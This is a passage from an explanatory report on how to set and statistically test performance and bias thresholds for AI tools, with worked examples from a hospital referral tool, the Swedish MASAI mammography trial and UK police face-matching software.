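A more basic objection is that no amount of discrimination is acceptable, so writing down a permitted amount is wrong. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the law as having zero tolerance for discrimination. By setting a tolerance of five points, the hospital also tells patients in group B that it has agreed in advance to serve them slightly worse. Suppliers may treat the limit as an allowance and stop improving once they are within it.

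The hospital can set a tolerance of zero for some conduct, such as lowering a patient's score because of ethnicity. Differences in measured results need a tolerance above zero, because two groups treated identically will rarely have exactly the same sensitivity in a finite test. Nearly every system would fail a limit of zero, and so would the nurses. When underlying rates differ between the groups, equality on every measure is impossible. If the hospital sets no limit, the gap is still there, and whoever reads the results can decide afterwards whether it matters.

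Assessors can also judge unfairness without percentages. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that a European Commission method for EU-funded AI researchers rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale, with no numerical scores and no averaging across rights. The ban on averaging is sensible, because good results on privacy shouldn't offset discrimination. But an assessor still has to decide whether a 12.5-point gap is, say, a moderate or a severe harm, and two assessors can disagree without either having to state a limit.

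The objection is strongest against a tolerance that gives legal protection, because a company that met it could defend a gap that it might easily have closed. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) suggests writing a margin into the AI Act so that developers who stayed within it could ideally avoid illegal discrimination. However, its experiments use a different threshold for each scenario to reflect the importance of context in EU law, which makes a general margin hard to write. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) questions what role, if any, fairness metrics can play in establishing legal compliance, and *Matching Code and Law* (2017) notes that indirect discrimination has no fixed quantitative threshold.

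Meeting a bias tolerance should therefore be a condition for using a system, but should never be used to defend the results. The hospital can require that staff stop using the tool if the gap exceeds five points, and that they explain any smaller gap and look for a cheap remedy. A four-point gap may still be unlawful if the hospital could have avoided it.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion implies the opposite objection, that numerical limits encourage organisations to treat people differently by race to meet them. This is a danger with selection rates, since an employer can raise the ratio between groups' rates by hiring to a quota. The danger is smaller with sensitivity, because a tool's sensitivity for group B rises only if it finds more of the sick people in that group. A supplier could still lower the cut-off for group B alone, which would raise difficult legal questions in many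 settings. Reading every vague letter a second time would narrow the gap without using information about anyone's language.

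## Testing whether a threshold has been met

When a group has few sick patients, luck can easily move its score across a threshold in either direction. The hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 85% in each language group. In group B, the patients whose first language isn't English, the referral tool found 32 of 40 sick patients last year, or 80%. If it had found two more, perhaps because two family doctors wrote clearer letters, it would have met the threshold.

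A test score is an estimate of how well the tool would perform on all the patients it might see. A confidence interval is the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with that score. For a score of 32 out of 40, the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 90%. If the hospital repeated the test many times with new patients, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the tool's true sensitivity. The 85% threshold lies inside this interval, so last year's results don't show whether the tool meets it for group B.

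### Comparing the interval with the threshold

A common way to calculate the interval is Wilson's formula. If the tool finds a share *p* of *n* sick patients, the two ends are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With *p* at 0.80 and *n* at 40, the ends are 65.2% and 89.5%.

The tool passes if the whole interval is above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. If the interval crosses the threshold, the result is undecided. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) applied this test to AI models' knowledge of the rules that Australian doctors must follow, such as which vaccines the government funds. The best of 28 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 scored questions correctly, or 92.7%. The interval ran from 87.1% to 96.0% and the threshold was 95%, so the result was undecided. Epstein estimates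 that it would take about 350 questions to show that a model with this score falls short of the threshold.

A hospital deciding whether to switch on a tool should treat "undecided" as "not yet", by comparing only the lower end of the interval with the threshold. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes tests for AI agents, proves that this limits wrong passes. If the tool's true sensitivity is below an 85% threshold, it can pass only when the whole interval lies above the true value, which happens at most 5% of the time with a 95% interval. Comparing the raw score with the threshold gives much weaker protection. In a test on 200 sick patients, a tool with a true sensitivity of 84% would score at least 85% about 39% of the time.

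The price of this protection is that good tools often fail small tests. The table uses the hospital's rule, a one-sided 95% bound.

| Sick patients in the test | Number the tool must find to show at least 85% | Chance of passing if its true sensitivity is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38 (95%) | 22% |
| 200 | 179 (89.5%) | 65% |
| 300 | 266 (88.7%) | 81% |
| 1,000 | 869 (86.9%) | Over 99% |

The referral tool found 180 of the 200 sick patients overall, so it passed, and it would still have passed with 179. A supplier with a good product therefore has a reason to pay for a larger test, which is the right incentive. But small tests are common. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) used lower bounds of this kind on groups of 60 to 150 cases. With 60 cases, a system would need 56 right answers to show that it is at least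 85% accurate.

The method of calculation can decide whether a close result passes. A one-sided bound puts the whole 5% risk of error at the lower end. For a result of 180 out of 200, that bound is about 86%, which passes an 85% threshold. An ordinary two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at each end, so its lower end is stricter. For the same result, it is 85.1% by Wilson's formula, which still passes, but just under 85% by the more cautious Clopper–Pearson method, which fails. The hospital should name the method in its requirement, because otherwise a supplier can try several and report the one that passes.

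The FDA requires companies to report confidence intervals when they submit AI devices for approval, according to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026). Researchers often omit such statistical evidence. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a 2023 conference. More than 80% claimed that a new method beat its rivals, but only 13% of the papers on classification backed this with a significance test. The typical lead in accuracy was one percentage point on a test set of 500 images, and confirming a lead that small would take at least eight times as many images. A buyer should therefore give little weight to a one-point difference between suppliers on a test set of that size.

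### Rare failures and the rule of three

Some requirements allow no failures in the test, such as the rule that the hospital's booking agent must never change another patient's record. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

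*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or approximately 3/*n*

This is the "rule of three", which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If the agent completes 300 runs without a failure, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If it fails once in 300 runs, that limit rises to about 1.6%. A perfect score on a small group is weaker evidence. Even if the tool had found all 40 sick patients in group B, the hospital could be 95% confident only that its sensitivity for that group is above about 93%.

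If the hospital tries five ways of provoking a forbidden action, it has five chances of being wrongly reassured. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* deals with a similar problem by dividing the 5% risk by the number of tests. With five tests, each would be allowed a 1% risk and would need about 460 clean runs instead of 300.

The 300 runs also have to be independent. An agent that handles one letter correctly will usually handle it correctly again, so running 30 letters ten times each is much weaker evidence than running 300 different letters. The limit applies only to the kinds of letter in the test. If none of the 300 had two patients' details on one page, the hospital can't use the result to judge how the agent handles letters that do.

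### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

The hospital also requires group B's sensitivity to be within five percentage points of group A's. Suppliers often respond to such a requirement by reporting that they found no statistically significant difference between the groups. In a significance test, the analyst assumes that the groups are equal unless the data strongly contradict this, which data from a small test seldom do.

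If the tool finds 37 of 40 sick patients in group A and 8 of 10 in group B, the 12.5-point gap isn't statistically significant. But its 95% interval runs from about 6 points in group B's favour to 44 points against it, so a supplier with these results has shown almost nothing about the size of the gap. The hospital's full results have the same gap with an interval of about 2 to 28 points. They are good evidence that the tool serves group B worse, but they don't establish that the gap is larger than five points.

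A non-inferiority test reverses the starting assumption. The analyst assumes that group B's sensitivity is at least five points lower, and the supplier passes only if the data rule this out. The data do so when the upper end of the confidence interval for the gap is below five points.

The right starting assumption depends on the purpose of the test. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes audits that certify a violation, where the priority is to avoid false accusations, from audits that screen for problems, where the priority is to avoid missing one. A court deciding whether to penalise a supplier has good reason to demand proof of a violation, while a hospital deciding whether to use a tool on its patients should want proof that the gap is tolerable.

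Unfortunately, this proof takes a lot of patients. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the sensitivities in the two groups, the number of sick patients needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₂(1 − *s*₂)] / margin²

The value 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly accepting the tool to 5%, and 0.842 gives a tool with no gap an 80% chance of passing. If sensitivity is 90% in both groups and the margin is five points, the formula gives 6.19 × 0.18 / 0.0025, or about 450 sick patients in each group. Group B has 40 a year, so the hospital would need more than eleven years of data. Because group A is four times as large, the hospital could include more patients from A and fewer from B, but it would still need about 280 from B, which would take seven years. If the tool's sensitivity were actually two points lower in group B, the hospital would need over 1,300 sick patients in each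 group to show that the gap is within the five-point margin.

No single hospital can run this test before deciding whether to buy, but a dozen similar hospitals could gather enough cases from one year's referrals by pooling their results. A supplier that sells to all of them could organise this. The hospital could also use older letters, as long as family doctors haven't changed how they write them. A ten-point margin would need only about 110 sick patients in each group, but the hospital would then accept up to four extra missed patients a year in group B instead of two, and should say so. If none of this is possible, the hospital should record that the question is unresolved, rather than that it found no bias, and add a safeguard, such as having a nurse read the vague letters.

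A margin fixed in advance can still be a poor one. *Review Highlights Gaps in Publicly Funded Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (James, 2024) describes a review of 114 British trials, most of which reported their margin but often without enough statistical justification.

### A margin fixed in advance: the Swedish mammography trial

The largest test of this kind for a medical AI system is probably MASAI, a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in southern Sweden. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could take over part of this work without more cancers going undetected. Their main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening doesn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years.

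The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), defines success as an interval-cancer rate no more than 20% higher with AI than without it. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, explain that the margin balances the number of interval cancers against radiologists' workload. At the comparison group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. People may well disagree about whether the time saved justifies that increase, but they could see the 20% margin and object to it before anyone knew the result.

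From April 2021 to December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the scores, and for the riskier mammograms the software also marked suspicious areas, so the trial tested the software and the radiologists together.

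The trial also had a separate minimum for safety. After 80,000 women had joined, the researchers could have stopped the trial if screening with AI found no more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. Screening with AI found 6.1 per 1,000 (interval 5.4 to 6.9), compared with 5.1 in the comparison group. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results.

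| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.2, so the trial narrowly met its margin. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. If the two groups had had equal numbers, the interval would have reached about 1.34 and the trial would have failed. Even 106,000 women were barely enough, because the precision of the result depends on the number of interval cancers, and there were only 175.

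ecancer also reports that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%, which the trial doesn't establish. The true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The case for better sensitivity is stronger, since chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 3% of the time. Most of the improvement comes from 76 extra cancers found at screening, and some of those might never have harmed anyone, although Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity also improved for invasive cancers, the more dangerous kind.

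The trial covered one country, one AI product and one type of mammography machine, and the radiologists were fairly experienced. The researchers did not collect data on ethnicity, so nobody can check how the system performs in different populations, as a breast imaging specialist points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). The software version also matters. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian mammograms, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, which the trial used. The newer version is probably better, but it would send different women's mammograms to a second radiologist, and the trial did not test that.

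### Similar scores from eight set-ups

The Swedish researchers used one version of the software throughout. An organisation using a tool built on a language model can choose among many sets of instructions, and Yorke's experiment shows how much can vary even when the scores barely change.

Yorke drew the experiment's 1,200 questions from 9,061 that MPs put to UK prime ministers between 1997 and 2008, taking 60 from most topics so that rare topics would be represented. The default set-up gave GPT-4o full descriptions of the topics, a coding rule and six examples. The other seven set-ups each made a reasonable change to the instructions, such as leaving out the examples, asking for reasoning first, or naming the MP's party.

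Accuracy across the eight set-ups ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant after Yorke corrected for the 28 comparisons between them. All eight would pass a 65% threshold, even at the lower end of their confidence intervals. Yet 24.3% of the questions got different labels from different set-ups, and for 215 questions some set-ups matched the human coders' labels and others did not. The confidence intervals account for chance variation in which questions were in the test, but not for the choice of instructions.

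Some of this variation would occur even with an unchanged set-up. Yorke ran the default set-up five more times, and pairs of runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average. The alternative set-ups disagreed with the default on 5.0% to 11.6%. The instructions therefore seem to matter more than random variation, although the repeat runs took place five months after the main experiment and the provider may have updated the model in between.

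Dropping the disputed questions raised the default's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%. It also changed the mix of topics in the 908 questions that remained, because it removed half of the questions about public lands. A supplier could exclude "ambiguous" cases in the same way to get a failing tool past a 75% threshold.

The 0.99 rule sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers to human reviewers, depending on the set-up, so an organisation that approved the rule after testing one set-up could badly misjudge how many reviewers it would need with another. In three of the set-ups, the most common topic was international affairs instead of government operations, which could matter to someone using the labels to describe what Parliament cares about.

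The experiment covers one task and one model, so the 24.3% may not carry over to other tools. Yorke ran 17 set-ups but could analyse only eight, because the raw outputs were lost when the cloud environment holding them was deleted. The way the procedure reads scores is open to doubt, and no human reviewers took part, so nobody knows how many errors they would have caught. These limits don't weaken the case for testing the exact set-up the hospital will use.

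### What a confidence interval leaves out

An interval around a test score accounts for chance in which cases were sampled, but not for differences between the test cases and the cases the tool will be used on. *New Report*, from the US government's measurement agency, NIST, separates accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population is harder to estimate, so its interval is wider, and even that interval is valid only if the test questions resemble the population. Epstein acknowledges that AusClinBench favours rules that are precise and easy to get wrong, and that 37% of its questions concern billing. A score of 92.7% on it is therefore not an estimate of how often a model would be right in a doctor's working week.

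Cases can also be too alike. Suppose the hospital's 200 sick patients come from 20 practices, ten from each, and letters from the same practice tend to succeed or fail together. To allow for this, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of patients per practice and *r* measures how alike results are within a practice. With *r* at 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, and the 200 patients provide only as much information as about 105 independent ones. A reader should be suspicious of a report that gives the number of letters but not the number of practices, or that doesn't explain how the testers chose the letters.

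If a hospital divides its patients into 12 groups and runs a significance test on each at the 5% level, it has about a 46% chance of finding at least one difference that is due to chance. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that standard measures often flag small groups because of noise while missing real disparities in larger ones. It uses the term "no-power zone" for the range where a group is too small to reveal a disparity. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) finds that research on tools that predict students' results neglects the same problem.

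Requiring evidence that the tool meets the threshold in every group creates the opposite problem, because good tools can often fail. If a good tool has an 80% chance of passing in each of 12 groups, and the results are independent, it has only a 7% chance of passing in all of them. A sensible compromise is to screen every group, then collect new cases for any group where the tool appears to perform poorly and test that group again. Tang and colleagues offer a method for limiting false flags when an auditor tests many groups at once. Readers of a report need to know the number of true cases in each group, because "no bias found across 12 groups" is very weak evidence if some of the groups had only three sick patients.

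**Uncertain reference labels.** A test also assumes that its answer key is correct. Epstein's key for a question on how long a teenager should take antibiotics after rheumatic fever came from a 2017 article that a 2020 guideline had replaced, so 19 of the 28 models got no credit for giving the current answer. Agreement among models doesn't reliably reveal such errors. On a billing question, eight of nine models agreed on an answer that contradicted the official source. If two of the answers marked correct for GPT-6 Astra Pro were actually wrong, its whole interval would fall below 95% and the verdict would change from "undecided" to "fail".

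Label errors can also make a tool look worse than it is. Suppose ten of the hospital's 200 "sick" patients never had the disease, and the tool correctly left eight of them unflagged. Its true sensitivity would be 178 out of 190, or 94%, although the test shows 90%. The hospital could ask a second specialist to review the diagnoses, but the specialist should check a sample of the tool's successes as well as its failures, because checking only the failures can raise the score but never lower it. A trustworthy report states who decided the right answers, how many people checked each one, and how often they disagreed.

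### Thresholds chosen after the results

A threshold means much less if someone picked it after seeing the scores. A supplier whose tool scores 87% can easily find reasons to set the threshold at 85%. AusClinBench shows that there can also be an incentive to raise a threshold. Epstein originally planned to use 90% but raised it to 95% after seeing early results, reasoning that one error in ten is too many for decisions about subsidies and vaccines. The higher threshold made it easier to conclude that models fail, and Epstein discloses that this conclusion would have kept the project going. Few test reports describe a change of threshold so openly. The change did not matter in the end, because GPT-6 Astra Pro's interval includes both figures.

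Testing a tool repeatedly makes it more likely to pass, even if the threshold stays the same. A tool exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test by luck, but about a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. Adding cases until the tool passes also raises the chance of a false pass, and Epstein points out that AusClinBench has no maximum number of questions to prevent this. The highest of 28 scores is also partly luck, so a buyer who picks the top scorer should test it again on new cases.

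The hospital can prevent most of this by sending the supplier a dated copy of its requirement before the test, including the threshold, the method of calculation, the number of cases and the rules for excluding cases. It should also ask for a list of every test the supplier has run on the product, including those that failed. When reading someone else's report, the hospital should check whether the threshold is dated, whether the score exceeds it by a suspiciously small margin, and whether the test set has a version number that suggests earlier attempts.

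## A worked case: face matching by UK police

UK police have searched custody photographs with face-matching software since about 2013. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and police set a cut-off above which a pair counts as a possible match. In autumn 2024, police chiefs raised the cut-off on the national system because of evidence of bias. They reversed the decision the following month because searches were producing fewer leads. Published tests and documents seen by journalists show much of what the chiefs knew at the time.

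### Live cameras and database searches

Live cameras compare the faces of people walking past with a watchlist of people the police want to find. POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, found that 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using these cameras as of March 2026. A similarity score above the cut-off alerts officers nearby, who may stop the person within minutes, so a false match harms a passer-by. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime, took the Metropolitan Police to court after a false match in London. He says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

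In a database search, police compare a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software returns a list of the most similar faces. A false match puts people in the database at risk, rather than the person in the picture, because someone whose old custody photograph looks similar may become a suspect.

For both uses, a lower cut-off finds more of the right people but produces more false matches. False matches also increase with the number of photographs searched, so a watchlist ten times as long gives roughly ten times as many false alerts at the same cut-off.

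### The legal duty to check for bias

In August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in the Bridges case that South Wales Police had used live face matching unlawfully. One reason was that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to equality. It had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased. It rejected the argument that officers' checks on each match were enough to meet the duty, partly because people also make mistakes in identifying faces.

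The judgment therefore requires forces to look for bias, but it doesn't specify how much bias is too much.

### The 2023 test of live cameras

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). On five days in 2022, 405 volunteers, most of them hired through acting agencies, made about 4,000 passes by police cameras in London and Cardiff. NPL compared the recordings with about 178,000 custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and White men and women, and then scaled the false-alert rates down to match a watchlist of ordinary size.

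The last two columns of the table apply the results to a crowd of 35,000 people, about one day's crowd on Oxford Street, assuming that 20 of them are on a watchlist of 10,000 photographs.

| Cut-off | Listed people recognised | Other people wrongly matched | Listed people found, out of 20 | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | Below 0.004% | 16 | Fewer than 2 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.014% | 17 | 5 |
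| 0.56 | 94% | 0.065% | 19 | 23 |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.60 to 0.56 would find about two more wanted people and cause about 18 more false alerts.

These errors were unevenly spread across ethnic groups. At a cut-off of 0.56, the software wrongly matched 33 volunteers with somebody in the full set of photographs. Of these, 22 were Black, 8 Asian and 3 White, although White volunteers made 45% of the passes. At 0.60, it wrongly matched only 7 volunteers, 4 of them Asian and 3 Black. Mansfield reports that the imbalance at 0.60 was not statistically significant, classes the software as equitable at that cut-off, and recommends using it or a higher one.

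That conclusion depends on how the study defined "equitable". A system qualified if there was no difference between groups, if the difference was not statistically significant, or if it was inconsequential in practice. The second condition is too easy to meet in a small test. If all the volunteers had been equally likely to be wrongly matched, there would have been only about a 2% chance that none of the seven was White. A reader would pick this comparison only after seeing the results, so it doesn't prove bias, but the results are a poor basis for ruling bias out.

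The same problem affects missed matches. At a threshold of 0.60, the software recognised Black women on 83% of their passes and everyone else on 90%. The *p*-value was 0.051, just over the conventional limit of 0.05, so the difference counted as equitable. The study's figures are compatible with any gap from zero to about 14 percentage points.

The test had other limits. All five days were sunny. The reference photographs were at most a day or two old, so the test couldn't show how well the software recognises people who have aged since their photograph was taken. The comparisons between ethnic groups left out people of mixed ethnicity. Most of the youngest volunteers came on the most crowded day, which makes it hard to separate the effect of age from that of the crowd. No police officer took part in checking the matches.

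Mansfield also tested database searches with the same software, and the right person came top every time, for every group. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, describes this as no demographic variation in performance. But the measure covered only searches for people who were in the database, so it did not count how often the software suggests a stranger when the right person isn't there. Another table in Mansfield's report gives some indication of this, as 11 of the 17 volunteers with a score of at least 0.56 against a stranger's photograph were Black.

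### The test of the Police National Database search

The national database uses different software, made by Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) report *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) describes a test with photographs of 401 people from the earlier study and a database of about 180,000 images. NPL ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. The false-match rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that returned someone.

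| Cut-off | Right person found | False matches, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, but nearly all of that difference came from Black women. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for White women. People under 42 also had far more false matches than older people.

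The Home Office and the police would not tell journalists which cut-off forces use, but the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that, at the operational setting, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In NPL's results, the software did so in 99.0% of searches at a cut-off of 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85. If the Home Office was referring to these results, the operational cut-off was probably about 0.80 or lower, where the disparities are large. The same summary says the problem occurs "in a limited set of circumstances".

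Police would also see different rates from those NPL measured. The real database is about 100 times larger than the test database, which would raise the number of false matches at any cut-off. It holds a different mix of people, and police often search with blurred CCTV images instead of clear photographs. The test is good evidence that the software treats groups differently, but weak evidence of how many people this affects.

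NPL points out that the mix of people on the lists can depend more on whose pictures the police search for than on the software. This is fair as a point about total numbers, since most people the police arrest are White men. But the software is still much more likely to confuse a Black woman in the database with another Black woman than to confuse two White women with each other.

### How police raised the cut-off and lowered it again

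In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey reconstruct the decision from documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from an NPL review that the system produced more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The NPCC ordered the cut-off to be raised, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches returning a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the NPCC reversed the increase the following month.

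According to the documents, the higher cut-off reduced bias by race, age and sex but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The forces said a tactic that used to work now gave results "of limited benefit".

There is a reasonable case for the police view. A missed match can leave a rapist unidentified, while a false one may take an officer only a few minutes to check. The latest version of the Cognitec software, which the police adopted in 2021, was a large improvement, producing seven times as many correct matches in Home Office tests the next year. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches.

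But the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. Out of every 100 searches, 42 stopped returning anybody, and the reported documents don't separate those that would have identified the right person from those that would have returned only strangers. If most would have returned only strangers, the higher cut-off saved work and protected innocent people, but if most would have been correct, the police missed many offenders. With clear photographs, NPL found that even a cut-off of 0.90 loses only about 8% of correct matches, but police pictures are often much worse, so that result can't show how many correct matches the police lost.

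The absence of reported wrongful arrests is also weak reassurance. Nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match, and a person who is questioned may never learn that a software match led police to them.

Critics objected to both the decision and the secrecy. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face matching, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and is unlikely to survive legal scrutiny. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this "disappointing", given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police. Several elected police and crime commissioners said in a statement from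 their association (APCC, 2025) that police had deployed the system without adequate safeguards.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) had already objected to relying on settings to control bias when NPL published its test of live cameras. The events of 2024 support that worry, because the people in charge can remove such a safeguard whenever they want by changing the setting.

### The human check

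The Home Office's main defence is that software never decides anything. A trained operator looks at each possible match, an investigating officer reviews it, and both must find other evidence before acting. After the NPL results, the police reissued their training and guidance to remind staff of these steps.

NPL did not test whether operators corrected the software's bias, which its report states was outside its scope, so the police were relying on a safeguard with no published error rate. People often accept wrong suggestions from software, and this task is harder than most because the software has searched millions of photographs for the most similar faces.

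Even if officers check matches well, the disparity may remain. Suppose police run 10,000 searches for Black women who aren't in the database and 10,000 for White women who aren't. At NPL's rates for a cut-off of 0.80, 990 searches in the first group and 10 in the second would return a false match. If officers reject 95% of these in both groups, about 50 remain for Black women and fewer than one for White women. The check prevents most of the harm, but Black women still face about 100 times the risk that White women do.

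In December 2025, the Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use database searches, which police call retrospective facial recognition (RFR). In a report published in November 2026, inspectors found that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Some users searched with pictures that were blurred or contained several faces.

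*Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, relays other findings from the inspection. Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Forces did not always record their use of the system, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. Missing records also prevent anyone from measuring how well the human check works.

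Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* describes an earlier report in which the inspectorate itself urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search the database before closing an investigation.

### What changed by late 2026

Essex Police responded very differently to evidence of bias. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the force paused its live cameras after academics found they were significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other ethnic groups. This shows that a police force can treat a disparity as a reason to pause a tool, although pausing one tool in one force is easier than restricting a search that every force uses.

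On 4 November 2026, the government announced a new law on police face matching. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises an independent watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology, along with compulsory independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. A code of practice will set the detailed standards. The announcement sets no maximum difference between groups, so the code will need to set one if the tests are to have a pass mark.

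The replacement for the Cognitec software has been slow to arrive. In December 2025, the Home Office expected operational tests early in 2026. It now says forces will be able to adopt the new software from 2027. The Home Office has also made stronger claims about the test results over time. In 2025, it said the software "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance", and in 2026 it called the software "without bias". The first statement depends on the cut-off the police choose and on the size of the test. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) reports separately that it tested the replacement on the same dataset as before, which includes roughly 400 volunteers.

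### Which requirements were missing

The table compares the public record with the six parts of a requirement that a system can fail.

| Part | Live cameras | Database search |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | NPL defined the rates of correct and false matches | NPL used the same measures, but forces complained about the number of leads |
| Value | A recommended cut-off of 0.60 or above, with no maximum error rate | No published limit on errors or on differences between groups |
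| Population | 405 volunteers | 401 people from the same dataset, mostly in clear photographs |
| Conditions | Watchlists of 1,000 and 10,000 photographs | A test database 1% of the real size, and an undisclosed operational cut-off |
| Certainty | No statistically significant difference | The same |
| Consequence | None in NPL's report | None that prevented the NPCC from reversing its own decision |

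The police had written process requirements for the database search: training, a visual check by two people, and further evidence before any action. But they had not set a required result for any of these steps, such as the share of false matches that operators must reject. The recommendation to use 0.60 for live cameras is better, because anyone can check whether a force follows it. However, 0.60 is a cut-off, not an acceptance threshold. A force could use it with a watchlist of 100,000 photographs and get about ten times as many false alerts as the table of live results shows.

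### Whether a bias tolerance would have changed the decision

Suppose that, before the NPL test, the NPCC had set two limits for groups defined by ethnicity and sex. No group's false-match rate could be more than two percentage points above the lowest, and no group's rate of correct matches could be more than five points below the highest. These figures were invented with knowledge of the results, so they illustrate the method but don't show what limits the police should have chosen.

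| Cut-off | Largest gap in false matches | Largest gap in correct matches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 points | 16.0 points | Fail |
| 0.85 | 1.2 points | 4.3 points | Pass |
| 0.80 | 9.9 points | 1.0 point | Fail |

The strictest cut-off fails because, at that setting, the system finds 99% of Asian men but only 83% of Black men. Raising the cut-off removes the disparity in false matches but creates this one, which would not show up in a test against a false-match tolerance alone. It might matter to victims if offenders from some groups become harder to find.

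The form of the tolerance also affects the choice of cut-off. The false-match rate for Black women is about 100 times that for White women at a cut-off of 0.80, but only about five times at 0.70. A limit on this ratio would therefore have favoured 0.70, even though 72% of searches for Black women return a false match at that cut-off.

The test also included only 60 Black women, too few to prove that any cut-off meets the two-point limit. Even if none of them had a false match, up to about 5% of all Black women could still be prone to one. Repeated searches for the same woman add little information because they aren't independent. NPL would have needed about 150 Black women with no false matches to show that the figure is below 2%.

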